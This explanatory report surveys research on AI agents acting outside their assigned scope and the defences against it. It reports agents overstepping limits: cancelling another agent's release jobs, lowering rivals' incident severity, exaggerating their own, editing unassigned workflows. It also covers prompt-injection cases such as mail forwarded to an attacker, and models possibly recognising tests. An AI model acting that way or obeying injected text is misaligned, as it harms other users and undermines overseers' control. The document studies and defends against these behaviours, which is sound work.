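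In the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues had set up to ask before continuing. The low rate probably depends on that setup, because Zhang and colleagues' agents overstepped in 18.1% of runs in OpenHands, about as often as in the other two frameworks. In a sample of 50 runs, human reviewers disagreed with about a quarter of the violations that Qu and colleagues' automatic judge had flagged.

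### What leads an agent to act on another's work

Kanchi (preprint, November 2026) investigates which conditions produce violations. In the main experiment, two agents running the same model each prepare a software release through their own release pipeline, an automated series of jobs that tests the software and gets it ready. Both pipelines share a small pool of machines. The written record assigns one pipeline to each agent, but their role on the platform lets them cancel jobs in either. If one agent cancels one of the other's jobs, the other's pipeline fails.

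If an agent's own result is Sᵢ and the other agent's is Sⱼ, its reward is

R = (1 − λ) Sᵢ + λ (50 + (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / 2).

The reward depends only on the agent's own result when λ is 0, and only on the difference between the two agents' results when λ is 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent is heading for a result of 0 while the other is heading for 100. Its reward will be 50 + (0 − 100) / 2 = 0. If it cancels the other agent's job, both end with 0 and its reward rises to 50, although its own release is no further along.

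Kanchi kept the task, tools and permissions the same and independently varied three things: whether the reward was independent or competitive, whether the prompt listed a concrete action on the other agent's pipeline among the options, and whether the prompt stated what that action would achieve. Each of the eight combinations had 52 runs per model, and the table gives the number of runs with a violation.

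| Reward | Action on the other's pipeline | Payoff | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either | Not listed | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | Not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | Stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | Not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed | Stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

In every condition, the agents had a tool that could cancel the other's jobs, but none used it to do so unless the prompt listed that action. Kanchi concludes that the agents' behaviour depends on how the prompt presents actions, not on permission. The experiment supports the claim about the prompt but can't support the claim about permission, because permissions never varied. An agent without the right to cancel the other's jobs couldn't have done so, whatever the prompt listed.

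There are other reasons for caution. In an earlier and smaller test, Kanchi's table shows one violation in ten runs by GLM-5 with no such action listed, although the text reports none. The agent that started behind never finished its own release in any of the 1,247 runs. Simulation shows that it could have finished with perfect play, but these agents may not have been able to finish honestly. The competitive reward is also unusual for office work, and the administrator's request includes no such reward. The practical lesson for tool design is that a tool for repairing one workflow need not list actions on the other 59.

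Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, committed no violations in 100 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each overstepped in nine of ten runs in the condition where the older models overstepped most often in the smaller test. But each newer model had only ten runs in that condition, and zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Another 20 of the 100 runs did not list the action, and hardly any model oversteps in that case. Kanchi cautions that Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was being tested.

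When the newer models refused, they cited harm or fairness about 88% of the time and ownership of the resource about 28% of the time. In ordinary deployments, a model that declines because an action would hurt someone may still make the well-meant edit to the onboarding workflow. AuthorizationBench tested that kind of case with other models. Its agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action did direct harm and in 20.8% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

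### Staying in scope and avoiding harm

Kanchi tested two defences in a second simulation, a queue of security incidents. Each of two agents has to resolve one incident before a deadline, and needs a shared escalation slot to do it. The system gives the slot to the incident with the higher severity. Both agents can finish with two rounds to spare if they behave properly, so a missed deadline is avoidable harm. An agent can delay the other by lowering the severity of the other's incident, which is outside its D, or by exaggerating the severity of its own, which is inside its D because the record assigns that incident to it.

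One defence is a policy check that refuses any action on a resource the record doesn't assign to the calling agent. The other is a smaller language model that takes the proposed action and the record as input, and allows or denies the action. Kanchi ran each of three models 40 times with no defence and 40 times with each defence.

| Model | Violations, no defence | Missed deadlines, no defence | Missed deadlines, policy check | Missed deadlines, judging model |
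| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Both defences stopped every violation. The policy check was certain to do so, because it applies the same rule that Kanchi uses to count violations. The fall in missed deadlines is more informative, because it shows that most of the harm came from actions outside D.

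Even with a defence in place, agents exaggerated the severity of their own incidents five times, and on one of those occasions the other agent missed its deadline. Neither defence could stop this, because an agent is entitled to set the severity of its own incident. To catch the exaggeration, a check would need information about the incident's actual severity from a source other than the agent. In a small demonstration, the judging model also wrongly blocked an action that would have helped the other agent, apparently because the action named that agent's incident.

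Keeping to the task is therefore not the same as avoiding harm. A scope check allows a repair that cancels the wrong people's licences but blocks a correct edit to the onboarding workflow that may be harmless.

Neither preprint measures how often agents overstep in companies, since both use simulated systems and short tasks. Kanchi's findings come from two simulations by one researcher, with fewer models in the main experiment. AuthorizationBench has the broader evidence that agents overstep under everyday pressures. Kanchi's experiment changes one condition at a time, so it is better suited to finding out why they do.

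### Train the agent, or enforce the limit?

Model developers rely heavily on training to keep agents to their task. In its guidance on how Claude should behave, Anthropic wants the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A model that is fixing one bug should point out others it notices but not necessarily fix them. The administrator's agent would then mention the fault in the onboarding workflow and leave it alone. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its rules for model behaviour, OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects.

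In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended, its "primary lever" and reports that Astra stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, told reporters that the company took particular care to teach Astra to stay within the user's intent, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI made these measurements itself, and it acknowledges that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Kanchi's experiment can't confirm the results, because Astra returned no text in most of its calls.

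The best argument for training is that nobody can write down every boundary. Kanchi points out that assignments change by the hour, much faster than permissions, and that no organisation issues a new access policy for each ticket. Employees are expected not to restart another team's service even if their permissions allow it, and Kanchi thinks agents should meet the same standard.

Training does not guarantee that agents will keep to their task, though, and its failures are hard to predict. After Claude models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company is expanding its alignment training, but calls the field "unsettled science".

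In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested whether limited credentials block requests outside an agent's task. He recorded each request that a model made after reading an injected instruction, then submitted the same request under broad credentials and under credentials limited to the task. Five small models made 2,054 requests outside the task. The broad credentials allowed 1,649 of them, and the limited credentials allowed none. Because the requests were identical, the whole difference came from the credentials. The limited credentials also blocked no legitimate requests after the injection. But Hagverdiyev had written the list of permitted actions for each task by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how a company would obtain such a list for thousands of different requests.

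The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of D someone can put into a form that software can check. A policy check can use an incident queue's record of who is responsible for each incident, but a sentence typed to an agent contains no such record. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) takes a middle position by training a model to set limits for the agents it delegates to. In its example, the untrained model gave a legal sub-agent a whole folder and three tools, while the trained one gave it a single document and one tool, and still completed the task. One example can't show how reliable this is, and the model that sets the limits can misread the request.

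Kanchi wants agents to respect their scope without being forced to, but concludes that enforcement must come from outside the model until they do so reliably. The results support this conclusion, since even the best configuration in AuthorizationBench overstepped in about one run in ten. Most companies buy their models and have little say in the training, but they decide which credentials an agent gets.

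## Can an agent's rights be cut down to the task?

Hagverdiyev's limited credentials blocked every request outside the task because he had written the list of permitted actions for each task by hand. A company that handles thousands of different requests needs another way to produce those lists, or a rougher limit that doesn't need them.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* distinguishes three ways an agent can have too much power. It has excessive functionality if it has tools its job doesn't need, excessive permissions if the login behind a tool allows more than the job requires, and excessive autonomy if it can take high-impact actions without anyone confirming them. The offboarding agent could have all three: a tool for disabling accounts, a login that opens all 60 workflows, and the ability to put its repair into service before anyone has seen it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that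 excessive agency rose from sixth place to third between OWASP's 2025 and 2026 lists.

OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises incoming mail through an extension that can also send mail. A malicious email leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The company could have prevented this with an extension that only reads mail, a login with a read-only scope, or a rule that the user presses "send" on every message. The read-only login is probably the most dependable, because it doesn't rely on the user's attention and the mail service enforces it even if the extension contains a sending function that nobody noticed.

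Most limits on an agent's autonomy require approval for single actions. The methods below mainly reduce the agent's tools and permissions, although several require a person to decide when no rule applies.

### Fixed tool lists and read-only modes

The simplest method is a fixed list of tools, which a developer writes once and uses for every request. OWASP advises developers to leave out open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command, and to supply narrow ones, such as one that only writes a file. A read-only mode is a short list of this kind. It would let the offboarding agent find the fault and describe the repair, but a person would have to make the change.

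A tool list limits which operations an agent can attempt, but not what it can attempt them on. If the agent needs the editing tool for one workflow, it gets that tool for all 60. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools to expose, but none checks by default whether a particular call, with its arguments, is authorised, so developers have to add that check themselves.

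Packaged extensions make the problem worse because a company may not know what they do. *SkillScope* (2026) analysed 68,312 published skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. It classified 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten, as over-privileged. In tests, its added constraints cut actions that went beyond the user's task by 88.56%, and the agents could still complete their legitimate tasks.

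### Checking every call and its arguments

A policy check can be much more precise if it looks at the arguments of each call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that places such a check between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments. In simplified notation, a policy for the offboarding repair could be:

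```text
allow   get_workflow    when workflow == "offboarding"
allow   get_run_log     when workflow == "offboarding"
allow   edit_workflow   when workflow == "offboarding"
forbid  disable_account
```

The check would then treat two calls to the same tool differently:

```text
edit_workflow(workflow="offboarding", ...)   → allowed by the third rule
edit_workflow(workflow="onboarding", ...)    → refused, no rule allows it
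```

Progent refuses anything that no rule allows, so the last line of the policy matters only if somebody later adds a broad rule that allows all account tools. The last line would still apply then, because Progent applies "forbid" rules first. A company can also put a "forbid" rule like this one in a separate, fixed policy that no task-specific policy can override.

A language model writes the task-specific rules. It bases the first version on the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside, so an injected instruction cannot influence that version. However, the request often doesn't contain enough information. For example, if the run log shows that the licence step gets its email addresses from a shared lookup workflow, the agent may need to edit that workflow too. Progent therefore lets the model propose changes to the rules as the agent learns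 more, and those proposals may draw on text that an attacker wrote.

To control the changes, Progent compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

so that it allows nothing the old one did not. A solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, makes this comparison, and no language model takes part in it. A proposal to restrict edits to the two steps in the wrong order would pass. A proposal to add the lookup workflow would need approval. The solver can detect that the agent's rights would grow, but not whether the agent has a good reason, because a real need and an injected instruction can produce the same proposal.

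Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of prompt injection, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these runs, Progent automatically approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore show that GPT-4o wrote fairly good policies, but provide little evidence about the value of the approval step. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and a human who reviewed the first policy and every expansion reduced them to zero.

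GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the gain is smaller with models that resist these attacks better on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded in 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it.

A policy that is too narrow does limited harm, because the agent receives an error message explaining the refusal and can try another route or give up. No error appears when a policy is too wide and lets a harmful action through. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions were so close to those of legitimate tools that the model allowed them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes more generally that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them.

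Neither benchmark tests ordinary overstepping, which Zhang and colleagues found to be more common than obedience to injected instructions. The check would work the same way, since it doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. But the model that writes the policy may interpret the request as broadly as the agent does. If it takes "fix the workflow" to include similar faults elsewhere, its policy will allow the edit to the onboarding workflow.

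### Computing the smallest set of permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, object to hand-written policies because they require security expertise, and to using language models in enforcement because they offer no rigorous guarantee. They instead derive an agent's limits from the permissions that online services already publish. These permissions partly form a hierarchy, because a broad OAuth scope may include several narrow ones. MiniScope chooses among the scopes with an integer program, a calculation that finds the combination of yes-or-no choices that minimizes a given quantity while meeting a set of conditions.

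A basic problem of this kind gives each scope s a cost cₛ, which is higher for more dangerous scopes, and a variable xₛ that is 1 if the agent receives the scope and 0 if it does not. The program then minimises

Σ cₛ xₛ, subject to Σ xₛ ≥ 1 for every call the task needs,

where the second sum runs over the scopes that permit that call. Suppose the workflow platform offers a scope for reading and editing workflows at cost 3, a scope for reading logs at cost 1, and an administrator scope that covers everything at cost 10. The repair needs all three kinds of access. The first two scopes provide it for 4, so the agent doesn't get the administrator scope.

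The answer depends on the weight given to each kind of access. Suppose the platform also has a scope that covers everything in one workspace, including its workflows, logs and forms. It reaches fewer workflows than the first two scopes together but adds the forms. Neither option contains the other, so somebody must decide how much worse it is to expose forms than workflows before either can be called the smallest. That decision is a policy choice, even though it enters the calculation as a number. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) investigates this problem and notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether their optimum is unique.

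The service's own scopes also limit how closely an agent's rights can match the task. If the only editing scope covers every workflow the administrator can edit, the narrowest permission that allows editing still includes all 60. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which instead derives permission for specific operations from the user's request. On the paper's own benchmark, PAuth allowed every harmless task and blocked every adversarial call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that dividing a request into permitted operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended.

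### Writing rules from trusted information

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system that also has a language model write a policy for each task, but fixes the policy before the agent starts. The model sees the request, the tool documentation and whatever the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, the trusted information included email addresses and file and folder names, but not the contents of emails. For the offboarding repair, the developer could mark the names of the workflows and their owners as trusted and leave out the text of the ticket. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. It limits the agent's rights for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the repository.

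Each Conseca rule includes a reason in plain language so that a user or an expert can check it. The check has to cover the rule as well as the reason, because the two can differ. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example of a task about urgent work emails, the reason limits recipients to users on the work email list, but the rule tests only for the company's domain. Someone who read only the reason would think the limit is narrower than the one the software enforces.

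The prototype ran 20 office tasks on a Linux computer with Gemini 1.5 Pro, another model from 2024, so its completion rates are now mainly of historical interest. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that forbade every change. It completed two fewer tasks with Conseca than with no policy, partly because Conseca blocked harmless steps that a task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing to it.

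The evidence on security comes from a single injected email with instructions to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This exception shows the method's main weakness. When a user asks an agent to follow instructions in a document, as in the common IT request "do what the ticket says", the policy's author must either read the document and risk being manipulated, or guess what it says.

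### Letting the user choose how much to allow

A user can settle some of these questions if the system offers better choices than "allow once" and "always allow". In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, a program that intercepts an agent's calls and stores the limits of what the user has accepted. When the offboarding agent first tries to read a log, the administrator might see options to allow access to this log only, every log in the workspace, or every log on the platform. If she chooses the workspace, later reads there go ahead without a prompt, but a read elsewhere triggers a new one.

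ConLeash describes each call by where its data comes from, where the data goes, whether the data is sensitive, and what effects the call has, such as reading, writing or deleting. An earlier grant covers a new call only if the call is no broader than the grant on any of the four. These descriptions form a lattice, in which some grants contain others and some cannot be compared. The wider options in a prompt are the next steps up the lattice. The user can also state firm rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending files from outside a project folder, and later grants cannot override them. A language model translates calls and firm rules into the system's terms, and fixed logic makes the decision.

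Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 partly synthetic sequences of calls. It let 98.3% of the harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls that should have led to a question or a refusal. They then replayed 50 real sessions, containing 1,435 calls, from six developers at two companies. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a limit. A standing "always allow" permission detected none, and Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model judges whether each action is risky, stopped six.

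That comparison favours ConLeash because Li and colleagues counted the crossings by ConLeash's own definition of a limit. They acknowledge that Claude Code's automatic mode is instead meant to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves. But one session shows why earlier consent matters too. An agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another, and the automatic mode approved the deletion as an ordinary local file operation.

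In a study, 16 participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual prompts. The higher rate is not necessarily a bad sign, because ConLeash's standing permissions were more limited. Participants also wrote 48 firm rules, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to translate. If the model misdescribes a call, the fixed logic still works reliably, but it bases its decision on the wrong description.

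### Access that outlives the work

A grant that fits the task exactly becomes too broad once the task, or even one step of it, is over. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this excess by counting the permissions that an agent could use at each step but did not need for that step.

Suppose the offboarding agent reads the log, edits the workflow and then replies in the ticket, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent holds all three throughout, it has two unneeded permissions at each step, or six in total when each is counted once per step. If it receives each permission only when needed but keeps it afterwards, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Both totals include three cases where the agent still holds a permission it has finished using. Granting permissions later removes only the cases where the agent holds a permission before it needs it. To remove the rest, the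 system has to revoke each permission after its last use.

Yu and colleagues compared four arrangements on 12 invented workflows. The table gives the averages.

| Permissions the agent holds | Total excess | Excess from finished permissions | Permissions left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything available in that area of work | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
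| Each permission from its first use onwards | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each permission for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, because Yu and colleagues specified in advance which permission each step needed. They also ran a small test with a live model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated mailbox. After the agent had sent an approved message, it received a delivery receipt containing an injected instruction to send another to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three runs with one-step permissions. The agent completed its assigned task in every run.

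In a real repair, the agent may edit the workflow, test it, return to the log and edit again, whereas no workflow in the comparison needed the same permission twice. If permissions were granted one step at a time, the system would have to make a new decision each time the agent returned to an earlier step, without a list of the steps in advance. A grant that ends with the task is easier to manage because the platform only has to detect when the task is over. The agent would keep none of the permissions afterward, but during the task the grant would still allow the misuse in the mailbox test.

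In a 2026 survey by Delinea, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. Some revoke access on a schedule, some wait for an audit, and some rely on employees to disconnect the tools. Almost all the leaders (99.7%) said they had a formal policy on what data AI tools may access, but only about 51% of organisations check access against it in real time. Delinea sells access-control software and so benefits from alarming results, and respondents were reporting on their own organisations. The survey is therefore better evidence that leftover access is common than of its exact rate.

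Revocation can also come too late. Help Net Security notes that some organisations can cancel a credential at once but need longer to end the agent's session, which may keep working in the meantime. Actions may also be waiting in a queue when the agent's authority changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. If a system approves a trade under version 41 and the agent's limit shrinks before the trade goes out, the last checkpoint rejects the trade because the current version is 42. Tests with a simulated broker showed that this works in one trading system. Other systems would also have to check the version at the point where the action takes effect, since a check at the start of the queue would miss the change.

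ConLeash's policy language cannot express a time limit such as "allow for today", so a narrow standing permission from Monday's repair would still apply on Friday unless something else removed it.

### Can the rules keep up with changing assignments?

Kanchi observes that assignments change by the hour, much faster than permissions, which suggests that setting limits for each task may be impractical in a large company. Ibrahim and Li go further and call it infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform, because agents can trigger so many kinds of action. They would instead limit which resources the agent can reach, and reuse the company's existing access rules.

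The work of writing rules is now a weak objection, because Progent and Conseca generate a policy for each request and nobody has to anticipate future tasks. Speed is also a smaller obstacle than it seems. In ConLeash, a language model takes 4.69 seconds to interpret each call, and applying the rules takes 8.2 milliseconds. Li and colleagues expect that preparing the interpretations in advance would remove most of the delay.

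A useful limit also doesn't need a complete list of operations. The offboarding policy needs only the name of the workflow to block the other 59. If each ticket listed the systems it concerned, a policy check could look up the current assignment at every call, and the assignment could change hourly without a new policy. This is close to what Ibrahim and Li recommend, with the ticket queue as the source of the narrower limit. Many companies would have to add a machine-readable field for these systems to their tickets.

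The objection is much harder to answer when it isn't clear from a request what the work will involve. Progent passes those cases to an approver. In its AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's rights, which Shi and colleagues consider a low burden. But if a company ran 1,000 tasks a day with five updates each, the same rate would mean 300 decisions a day. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the ConLeash study said beforehand that they used "always allow" just to dismiss prompts.

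Small errors also add up over a long task. In test sequences that used tools from several servers, ConLeash decided 95.7% of individual steps correctly but got every step right in only 82.6% of sequences. Roughly one task in six would therefore involve an unnecessary prompt or a missed violation.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that there is no agreed way to evaluate these methods, and recommends that studies report wrongful refusals, the burden on users and delays as well as blocked attacks. No study described here followed a company that used task-level limits in daily work, so their drawbacks at scale are still unknown. For now, the limits suit frequent requests that name their target, such as a password reset or a repair to a particular workflow. For a request such as "find out why offboarding is slow", a company can start the agent in read-only mode and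 write the narrower policy once the agent has identified what needs to change.

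## What do team workspaces, drafts and publishing rights hold back?

A policy that names the offboarding workflow still allows a faulty edit to it, so somebody has to review the edit before the next employee leaves. A draft gives them time to do this, and publishing rights determine who decides whether to publish it. A team workspace limits how many workflows and stored logins one bad edit can involve.

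### The path of a change

On a platform with all of these controls, a change is a draft, in review, published or withdrawn. Moving it from one state to the next requires a right.

| Step | State afterwards | Right needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the live workflow and edit the copy | Draft | Edit |
| Ask for a review | In review | Edit |
| Accept or reject the change | Still in review, or draft again | Review |
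| Replace the live version | Published | Publish |
| Take the workflow out of service | Withdrawn | Publish or administer |

The offboarding agent needs only the edit right. It can repair the workflow and ask for a review, and then it has to wait.

A Jira workflow is a series of transitions between statuses, and administrators can attach rules to each transition. A condition limits which transitions an agent may perform, a validator blocks work that isn't ready, and an approval step holds the work until a person accepts it. Atlassian points out that adding an agent to a transition determines when the agent runs, not whether anyone approves the result.

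Withdrawing a faulty version stops later runs, but accounts it has already disabled stay disabled until someone restores them. Turning off the tool that built a workflow may not stop the workflow. According to Slack's *Manage Workflow Builder access and features*, workflows stay active after a company disables Workflow Builder, Slack's tool for automating routine tasks. To stop one, an administrator has to become a manager of that workflow and remove it, or ask an existing manager to remove it.

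### What a workspace bounds

A team workspace typically holds a set of workflows, the stored logins they use, and a list of members and their roles. If the offboarding workflow's workspace contains 15 of the administrator's 60 workflows, an agent confined to that workspace can't see or edit the other 45. If the platform also stores logins separately for each workspace, the agent can't add a step that uses another team's login.

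The stored logins need the most attention because they give access to systems outside the workspace. The offboarding workflow's login to the staff directory can disable any of the 4,000 accounts, whether its workspace holds 15 workflows or one. To reduce that access, the company has to give the login fewer rights. It can also move the login to a workspace that fewer people and agents can edit.

Vendors define workspaces differently. In ChatGPT, a workspace is the company's whole installation, and groups serve as teams. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an agent's owner can share it with a group, and access then follows the group's current membership. A person who has access through several groups gets the highest level among them, so checking one group isn't enough to know what that person can do. Alation, which sells data cataloguing software,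 doesn't separate workflows by team. According to its *Roles and Permissions*, every user can see every workflow, and only roles and ownership limit who can change it.

### Drafts in workflow tools

Tines sells a platform on which security and IT teams automate their work. It calls a workflow a story, and by default every edit to a story takes effect immediately. Tines' *Change Control* describes the alternative, which a team can switch on for a single story and a company can make the default. The live story becomes read-only, and a change then goes through these steps:

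1. A user creates a draft, which is an editable copy of the story. Several people can work in one draft, and a story can have several drafts.
2. The user tests the draft. It cannot run autonomously, and its actions stop processing requests after 30 minutes without activity.
3. The user requests a review, and the platform displays the differences action by action.
4. A reviewer approves or rejects the change. Unresolved comments don't block approval.
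5. Someone pushes the approved change to the live story, where all of it takes effect at once.

By default, anyone with an editor's role can approve changes, so the same group of people writes and approves them. A team can restrict approval to the story's owners. *Story level required change request approvals* (Grabos, 2025) announced this option in July 2025. Tines also advises customers to turn on approval requirements for all updates to stop one user from requesting and approving the same change. Without that setting, an agent with an editor's role may be able to approve its own work.

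In the last step, when someone pushes a change, runs already in progress switch to the new logic. A reviewer can easily overlook this risk. Suppose the old offboarding workflow has just deleted a leaver's email address and is about to look up their licence when the agent's repair goes live. The repaired version puts the licence step before the deletion. The run has already passed that point, so it could finish without cancelling the licence. The repair is correct, but the company should publish it when no run is under way.

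In Slack, all members except guests can create workflows by default. Administrators can restrict this with the "Publish Workflows" setting and can also limit which steps and triggers people may use, but neither control requires a second person to review a workflow. New restrictions also leave existing workflows unchanged, so an administrator who decides that a step is too dangerous has to find the workflows that already contain it.

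Alation uses "draft" differently, for an agent that only its owner and administrators can see. An owner with an ordinary working role can publish the agent to everyone with one click, so the published badge doesn't show that anyone checked it.

Box, which stores business documents, has announced Box Architect, a tool that will build workflows from plain-language descriptions. Help Net Security's *Box pairs agentic workflow plans with new threat protections* reports that teams will be able to test workflows on real content before they go live, and that administrators will publish them across the company. Every step is meant to respect the documents' existing permissions. These features are only planned, and it is unclear from the report whether a team could publish a workflow for its own use without an administrator.

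### Drafts of code

Programmers have worked with drafts for much longer. On GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, a developer edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and opens a pull request to propose merging it into the main version. GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, also opens pull requests, but it can push to only one branch. Its pull requests start as drafts, and it cannot mark them ready for review, approve them or merge them. Only people with write access to the repository (the project's store of code) can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else.

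When someone asks Copilot for a change in a repository that requires approvals, their own approval doesn't count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Another reviewer has to approve the change.

This only helps where the repository requires approvals. A GitHub repository can require a pull request for every change without requiring anyone to approve it. In such a repository, the administrator could apparently ask Copilot for a change, mark it as ready and merge it herself. Copilot's limits would still require a person to act before the change went live, but that could be the same person who asked for it.

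### Drafts of infrastructure

Teams use HashiCorp's Terraform to create servers, networks and access rules from descriptions in text files. The command `terraform plan` compares the files with what exists and lists everything Terraform would create, change or destroy, and `terraform apply` makes the changes. If a team applies a saved plan, Terraform carries out the listed actions, but it rejects the plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made. Without a saved plan, `apply` computes a new one and prompts for confirmation, though an option turns the prompt off.

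Reviewers can see effects in a Terraform plan that they could miss in the configuration text. For example, a one-line edit to a database's settings can force Terraform to destroy the database and create an empty one, and the plan lists both actions. An agent can also run `plan` with a read-only login, while an automated pipeline holds the write login and runs `apply` after a colleague has accepted the change. Terraform doesn't require this separation, and anyone with the write login can run both commands.

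The plan covers only what Terraform itself will do. If Terraform managed the offboarding workflow, the plan for the agent's repair would list one changed workflow, but not the accounts that workflow would disable over the following months.

### OpenAI's workspace agents

OpenAI's workspace agents are agents that employees build in ChatGPT for repeated tasks and then share with colleagues. Here the agent is itself the thing that goes from draft to published. The feature is off by default for large customers at launch, and administrators can assign four rights separately:

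| Right | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| Use agents | Browse and run them |
| Build agents | Create, edit and duplicate them |
| Publish agents | List them in the company's directory |
| Publish with agent-owned connections | Publish agents that use a stored login, either personal or shared |

Separating the last right from ordinary publishing makes sense because an agent with a stored login may give the whole company new access, while an agent that uses each employee's own login gives nobody new access.

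The separation becomes weaker once an agent exists. Its owner can give colleagues permission to chat with it or to edit it, and editing permission includes publishing new versions. Editors share one draft, and users stay on the published version until someone publishes that draft, according to an earlier edition of OpenAI's help page. The draft therefore protects users from half-finished work but not from an editor's bad judgement, because OpenAI describes no step where a second person must approve the new version. Editors can't delete the agent, make other people editors or change who in the company can find it.

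OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that, by default, an agent asks for approval during a run before any action that writes to another system, but that the agent's author can change this. For some apps, the author can choose "Never ask" or require approval only for certain actions. A company that relies on these prompts therefore relies on every author to leave them on. Administrators have firmer controls because they decide which apps and actions are available and can limit the inputs those actions accept across the company.

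Authors can add similar limits to a single agent, such as allowing email only to one domain. They describe the limit in ordinary language, ChatGPT generates a rule, and the author reviews it. These rules restrict the agent's requests to an app but don't filter what the app returns. If a rule forbids searching mail for the word "confidential", a permitted search for something else can still return a message that contains it.

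Administrators can unpublish or delete an agent, and authors can republish an earlier version. OpenAI advises companies to decide how they will review, approve and roll back changes before widely deploying agents that write to other systems.

The earlier help page also described a test plugin that let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edit and publish workspace agents. Codex was supposed to publish only when a user explicitly asked. This rule relies on Codex following it, so a company that wants to be certain Codex won't publish unasked would have to run it for a user who has no right to publish.

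### When a test touches live systems

Tines' *What is change control?* describes drafts as isolated copies of a workflow in which a team can test without risk to production, but the outside services that a draft calls may not be isolated. According to Tines' documentation, a team can make a draft use test versions of those services by setting up test values for its stored logins, or by writing a condition that selects a different login in drafts. A team that does neither should assume that its draft will call the live services.

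Suppose the agent tests the repaired offboarding workflow by running the draft with a current employee's details. The first step uses the real login to the staff directory and disables that person's account, even though the workflow is still a draft. Tines also lets users run a draft on events from the live story, which makes tests realistic but also more likely to involve real people.

The remedy is to test drafts with a dummy employee and a test login for each outside system. A platform could refuse to run any draft step that has no test login, so that a forgotten setting stops the test instead of letting the draft reach production. But a draft that works against a test directory may still fail when it goes live, for example because the live login lacks a permission.

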